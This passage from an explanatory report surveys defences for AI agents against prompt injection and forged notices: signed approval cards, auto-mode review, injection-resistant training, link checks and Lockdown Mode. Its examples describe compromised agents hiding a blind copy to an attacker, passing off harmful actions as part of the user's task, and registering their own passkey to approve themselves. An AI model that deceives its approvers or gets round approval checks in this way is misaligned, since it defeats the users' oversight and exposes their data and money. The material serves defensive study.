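In *SecureClaw*'s comparison, Progent completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL. At least 20 of the 629 attacks succeeded against Progent.

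### What the user sees and approves

When a policy refuses an action, the user can often still approve it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes two conditions for a useful approval. A compromised agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action the software then carries out. The second condition comes from European payment rules, which tie a payer's authentication code to the amount and payee that the payer saw.

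They built a system called Agent Step-Up to meet both conditions:

1. The agent sends its proposed tool call to a gateway on a separate computer.
2. The gateway converts the call and all its inputs into a standard description and computes a hash of it.
3. The gateway uses the description to generate a card, which the user opens on their phone. The card lists every recipient and marks any new one. The agent's own explanation appears in a separate box labelled as untrusted.
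4. If the user approves, the phone signs a value that depends on the hash.
5. The gateway carries out the call it stored in step 2. If the agent resubmits the call with different inputs, the gateway rejects it.

In one test, an agent emailed a report as requested but also sent a blind copy to an attacker. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All of them approved the action when they saw the agent's description, which left out the copy, but refused it when they saw the card. Across 23 attacks, the refusal rate rose from 30% to 98% with the card. The models also refused 16% of harmless actions shown on a card, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Excluding those cases, they refused about 2%.

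The agent's explanation can still undermine the card. In simulations with AgentDojo attacks, a compromised agent described each harmful action as part of the user's task. An approver that checked the card against the task let through 3% of the attacks, but 54% when it saw only the agent's description. An approver that believed any explanation on the screen let through 54% even with the card, and 5% when the researchers removed the explanation.

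Using a phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted card on the agent's own computer, but none of the tests gave the attacker control of the computer's screen. Sending many requests in a row still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials, despite limits on the number of requests. The study had no human participants, so that range depends on assumptions about how often a person would miss a problem.

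Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten agent runtimes and software kits. They were able to test eight approval mechanisms for whether an action could be changed after approval, and in four it could. They tested seven mechanisms for limits on repeated requests and found none. From reading the programming interfaces, they concluded that none of the ten produced an approval record that an outside party could verify.

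For the bank notice, the card would accurately show the forger's account number, and the user could still approve it. In the email test, the card revealed a recipient the user had never mentioned. But "Deal with the notices" doesn't specify any account, so the number on the card doesn't conflict with the request. The user would have to check the number with the company before approving it.

### How often people refuse

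In August 2026, Willison reported on Anthropic research in which 1,053 paid developers used a programming agent. Partway through each session, the testers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Auto mode, a setting in which a model instead of the user reviews the agent's actions, would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

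Anthropic published these figures when it made auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans, and the comparison supported that decision. People might also pay more attention to an occasional question about money than to one of many requests in a programming session. But the command was recognisably dangerous, whereas people can't tell a forged account number from a genuine one by looking at it.

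### Training models to resist injection

Developers also train models to ignore instructions in retrieved text. SecAlign, for example, trains a model on inputs that contain planted instructions, so that it learns to prefer answers that follow the user's request. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that helps the company find and fix weaknesses in its browser agent before criminals exploit them. The attacker improves through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

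Shi and colleagues tested two resistant models in AgentDojo. Without other defences, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B and 6.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4. Adding Progent reduced both rates to 0.5% or less, so training and outside rules can complement each other.

More recent figures are lower. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents that were publicly available as of July 2026, using 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The result covers the models and auto mode together, so it doesn't show how much training contributed. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that auto mode could stop a malicious software package whose documentation presented the harmful step as normal setup.

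Other attacks may also succeed more often. When Edelman and colleagues imitated the structure of a conversation, Claude Opus 5 followed forged requests about as often as genuine ones, though they tested it without auto mode. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, but it describes a 2025 email attack that worked half the time in testing.

Neither this training nor the probes that detect role spoofing would help much against the forged notice, which may contain no instructions and imitate only the bank.

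### Link checks and Lockdown Mode

Some products limit what an agent can send out. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a web address can itself carry private data, which the website receives when the agent opens the link. ChatGPT therefore opens a link automatically only if the exact address is in an index of public web pages. The crawler that builds the index has no access to users' conversations, so an indexed address is unlikely to contain a particular user's data. If the address is missing, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites inadequate, partly because a trusted site can redirect the agent elsewhere.

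The check protects the user's data, but OpenAI states that it does not guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy. A forger's page could pass if the crawler had already recorded it, and a genuine notice at an address unique to the customer would trigger a warning. A user who took the warning as a sign of forgery could therefore reject the real notice and accept the false one. According to an OpenAI help page, the company also requires confirmation for every link to websites that have asked not to be catalogued.

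Fixed limits can also have gaps. Claude's tool for fetching web pages was supposed to open only addresses that came from the user or a search, but it also accepted links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how a researcher used this exception to obtain a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed the exception.

Lockdown Mode is an optional, stricter setting in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it limits or turns off live web access, Agent Mode, connections to outside services, file downloads and several other features. ChatGPT can then browse only stored copies of web pages. OpenAI introduced the setting for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. It is meant for high-risk users, such as executives and security teams, and OpenAI says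 most people don't need it.

With Agent Mode off, ChatGPT could not use a browser to change the regular payment. But workplace administrators can keep particular apps and actions available, so the protection there depends on their choices. Lockdown Mode also doesn't stop false information from reaching the user. If the user uploaded the forged notice and asked what to do, ChatGPT might repeat the new account number, and the user might pay it. OpenAI warns on its help page, which Willison quotes, that an injection in an uploaded file could still affect the accuracy of a response.

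### Releasing a genuine notice

The main objection to strict isolation is that it blocks genuine notices along with forged ones. As in SudoBench, blocking forged requests does not get the genuine ones done. An agent that never updates an account number is safe from this fraud, but the user has to make every change.

A policy can avoid this by refusing the new number only until something outside the notice supports it, such as a verified source. If the runtime confirms the bank's signature, or finds the same notice in the user's account on the bank's website, it can change the label on the account number to one the policy accepts. Costa and colleagues note that email authentication could supply trusted labels for senders' addresses in FIDES. They did not use it in their tests, and labelled as untrusted every field that AgentDojo's attacks targeted. The agent failed one ordinary task, finding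 a password-reset link in the user's email, because it couldn't tell trusted senders from untrusted ones.

Ma and colleagues' results suggest that source information could recover some of the lost usefulness. But neither their tests nor the AgentDojo tests of CaMeL, FIDES and Progent used signed documents, so how well isolation works with real signatures is still unknown.

The other way to release a notice is a fresh approval, which works even if the bank signs nothing, as long as the user confirms the new details with the company. Asking about every notice would encourage people to approve without checking, so it makes sense to combine the two methods. With the invented error rates from the earlier cost example, an agent that asked only about notices that failed the check would ask the user about 201 questions per 1,000 notices, instead of 1,000.

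Each release should also be narrow. A verified notice from the bank might justify changing the account number for one existing payee, subject to the bank's check that the name matches the account. The notice should not let the agent add a payee or raise the amount. The release must depend on something the forger doesn't control. In Garby and colleagues' banking test, it depended only on the user's general request to follow a file, and a forged file met that condition just as a genuine one would.

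### What still has to be authenticated

How much an agent needs to know about a document's author depends on what a forger could achieve with it.

| What the forger wants | What can stop it without identifying the author | What still requires authentication or approval |
|---|---|---|
| The user's private data | Limits on recipients and links | Sending the data to a new but legitimate recipient |
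| An action unrelated to the user's task | A plan that the agent fixes before reading | Adding a legitimate task that arises from a document |
| A payment to the forger's account | A ban on account numbers from documents | Making a genuine change |
| A false belief in the user's mind | None of these defences | Telling the user whether the notice is genuine |

These defences also depend on identifying the user correctly. CaMeL trusts the user's request and builds its plan from it. When a researcher posed as the owner of the agent Ash, CaMeL would have built a plan from the impostor's instructions if it had been running. Labels on retrieved documents would not have helped, because the false instructions arrived as the user's request.

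Approvals have the same weakness if an attacker can give them in the user's name. Agent Step-Up verifies them with a passkey, a cryptographic key on the user's phone. The gateway accepts a user's first passkey only with a one-time code, sent to the user by a route the agent can't access. Without that code, Kodathala and colleagues point out, a compromised agent could register its own passkey before the user does and then approve its own actions.
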